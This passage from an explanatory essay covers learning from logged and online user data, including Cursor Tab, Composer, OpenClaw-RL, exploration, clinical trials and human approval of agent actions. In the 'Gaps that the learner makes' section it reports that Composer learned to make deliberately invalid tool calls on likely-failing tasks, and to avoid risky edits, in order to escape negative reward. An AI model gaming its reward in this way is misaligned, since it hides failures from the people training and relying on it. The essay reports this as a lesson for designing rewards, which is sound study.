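The number of call-backs per log rises from 100 to about 9,200, so the evidence about call-backs grows along with their probability. If call-backs started to produce worse results, perhaps because staff had time to do only a few well, this would show up in the next log.

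Liu and Xiong also test each new policy on a fresh log before deploying it. They estimate its gain over the current policy, subtract a margin for chance, and accept the new policy only if the result is above zero. A long series of such tests would eventually let a harmful update through by luck, so they halve the permitted chance of error every round. In the help desk's first round, the gain is only about 0.001, and 10,000 fresh tickets give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.00025. A desk with a few hundred tickets per round would probably never find an update that passes, so it would keep its current policy.

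The last column of the table stays at zero because the formula multiplies, and one and a half times zero is zero. Running the loop longer can't change this. An action with a propensity of one in a billion is in practically the same position. The formula could raise its propensity above one half within about 60 rounds, but the action would almost never appear in a log, so there would be no outcomes to justify raising it.

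Somebody has to add such an action from outside the loop. The manager could give replacements to 1 per cent of tickets for one round, and from then on the loop would treat them like call-backs. Long sequences of decisions also need exploration. Collecting data in rounds can avoid the exponential data requirement that Xiao and colleagues proved for a logging policy fixed in advance, but only if the learner deliberately tries steps that are missing from its logs.

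### Systems that learn from their users

Several AI products already run this loop on real or simulated users.

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company deploys a new version to users and uses their reactions in the next training step. A simple version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the best policy makes a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion, among other things.

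Jain's training formula is valid only for data from the policy currently in training, which is why Cursor deploys so often. Importance weights could correct for older data, but with fresh data nearly every weight is 1, so little correction is needed. Cursor can deploy this often because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and a bad suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment.

The company's agent Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks, learns in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real sessions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases it. They trained Composer on real sessions because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

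*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to personal assistants, using the user's next message as evidence of how good the last reply was. A judge model reads the message and rates the reply good, bad or neutral. For example, a user who asks the same question again is probably unhappy with the first answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, the researchers are a Princeton group independent of the team behind the open-source agent OpenClaw.

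| System | Interval between versions | Source of the reward | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours, including data collection | Whether users accept suggestions | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Composer | About 5 hours at the fastest | Users' responses to the agent's work | Edits that users keep +2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups −3.13%, waiting time −10.3% |
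| OpenClaw-RL | A training step after every 16 samples | A judge model's reading of the next message | Learned users' preferences in about 10 sessions, compared with 14.5 for the better of two memory systems |

The evidence behind these gains varies. Tab's two figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model mostly learned to withhold suggestions that were likely to be unwelcome. Composer's figures are the strongest evidence of the three about real use because they come from an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. But they are small, and Jackson and colleagues publish no sample sizes or margins of error.

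OpenClaw-RL's users were language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who gave the agent school mathematics problems. The student wanted answers that didn't look machine-written, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row. OpenClaw-RL needed fewer sessions than the memory systems when all three users trained one shared model. When each user trained a separate model, OpenClaw-RL took 15.0 sessions and the memory systems took 15.1. The agent could already write plainly or warmly when asked, so the training only had to make existing behaviour more common.

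OpenClaw-RL also uses evidence that ordinary logs lack, about actions the agent didn't take. When a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns the message into a short hint, and the same model, shown the hint, scores the words of the original reply again. Training then moves the model towards what it would have written with the hint. The correction is still only the user's opinion of the better action, and nobody has seen the outcome of that action.

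Wang and colleagues found that the change must stay small here too. They choose the hint whose preferred words overlap most with those the model already favours, and limit how much any word's probability can affect training. With a larger model, choosing hints at random raised the average number of sessions from about 12 to 16.

#### Gaps that the learner makes

A system that collects its own data can also create new gaps in that data. Cursor's engineers originally discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded sessions never earned it a bad reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. If nobody had corrected the reward, the share of sessions with edits would have fallen sharply.

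The inverse propensity estimator also counts missing rewards as zero, but a learner that chooses its own actions can come to favor actions that produce those zeros. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken commands as failures and adjusting the reward for edits.

Tab earns zero reward when it shows nothing, which carries a similar risk. If the model wrongly predicts that users will reject a certain kind of suggestion and stops showing it, no new data will correct the mistake. Some randomness in what it shows is necessary to keep collecting data on those suggestions.

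New data don't correct a badly chosen reward either. GitHub first optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that this can favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began counting how many characters programmers accept and keep.

### Where trials are dangerous or forbidden

A rejected line of code harms nobody, but Douglas and colleagues point out that live experiments can be unethical in fields such as medicine. Outcomes may also arrive too slowly for repeated rounds. The eleven rounds needed to make call-backs the most common response would take a little over two days at Composer's pace, but 55 years if each round required five years of follow-up to see which patients survived.

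Missing outcomes are hardest to collect when they are rare disasters. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an action causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without one. If the true risk is one in 1,000, that many trials will cause about three disasters on average. When the harm is irreversible, such as a death or the destruction of the only copy of a database, it is sensible to learn instead from simulations, copies that can be restored, or knowledge of how the action works.

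Between free experimentation and none, some partial measures remain.

#### Randomising among options that experts consider equal

Clinical equipoise, a term Benjamin Freedman introduced in 1987, is honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. In that situation, assigning patients at random doesn't knowingly give anyone inferior care. The timing of vasopressin in septic shock seems a good candidate for random assignment, since doctors' practice varies and the evidence so far comes from records. If 40 per cent of patients die under usual care (an invented figure), the 19 per cent lower odds of death that Kalimouttou and colleagues reported would mean that about 35 per cent die. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

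The help desk could collect the missing outcomes without solving fewer problems, by its clerks' own estimates. Suppose the clerks expect repairs and call-backs to work equally well on the 1,000 tickets that now get one or the other. Tossing a coin for each ticket would produce about 500 call-backs instead of 100 and reduce the standard error of the call-back success rate from 0.046 to 0.020. The help desk would also solve about 40 more problems, because call-backs work better on these tickets than the clerks think.

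This method can't collect data on an action that experts unanimously reject or have never thought of. No clerk considers a replacement equal to a refund, so the trial would leave out replacements. The trial is least likely to reveal the experts' biggest mistakes, because their opinion decides which actions get data.

#### Small trials

New drugs usually go first to a few dozen people, often at low doses that doctors raise in steps. Such a trial can reveal large benefits and common harms, just as twenty replacements are enough to show that replacements beat refunds, but it reveals little about rare harms. If none of 30 patients dies, the true death rate could still be almost 10 per cent, and if none of 300 dies, it could be 1 per cent. Each stage therefore justifies only a somewhat larger one, and an organisation has to keep watching for harms after it adopts the action for everyone.

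#### Human approval

An agent can also propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. This prevents mistakes the person recognises, but every refusal leaves an outcome missing, as every jailing did for the bail judges. Selective approval can also bring confounding back. Suppose an agent at the help desk proposes 100 replacements and a supervisor approves the 40 that look most promising. If 38 of those succeed, the log shows a success rate of 95 per cent. If 42 of the other 60 would also have succeeded, the true rate for all 100 is 80 per cent.

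The desk can limit the damage by logging refused proposals with the reasons, and by accepting or refusing at random when the supervisor has no strong view. Proposals she considers dangerous are still refused, so their outcomes stay unknown. In those cases she relies on her own judgement of what would have happened, and she can't learn from the log how often she is right.
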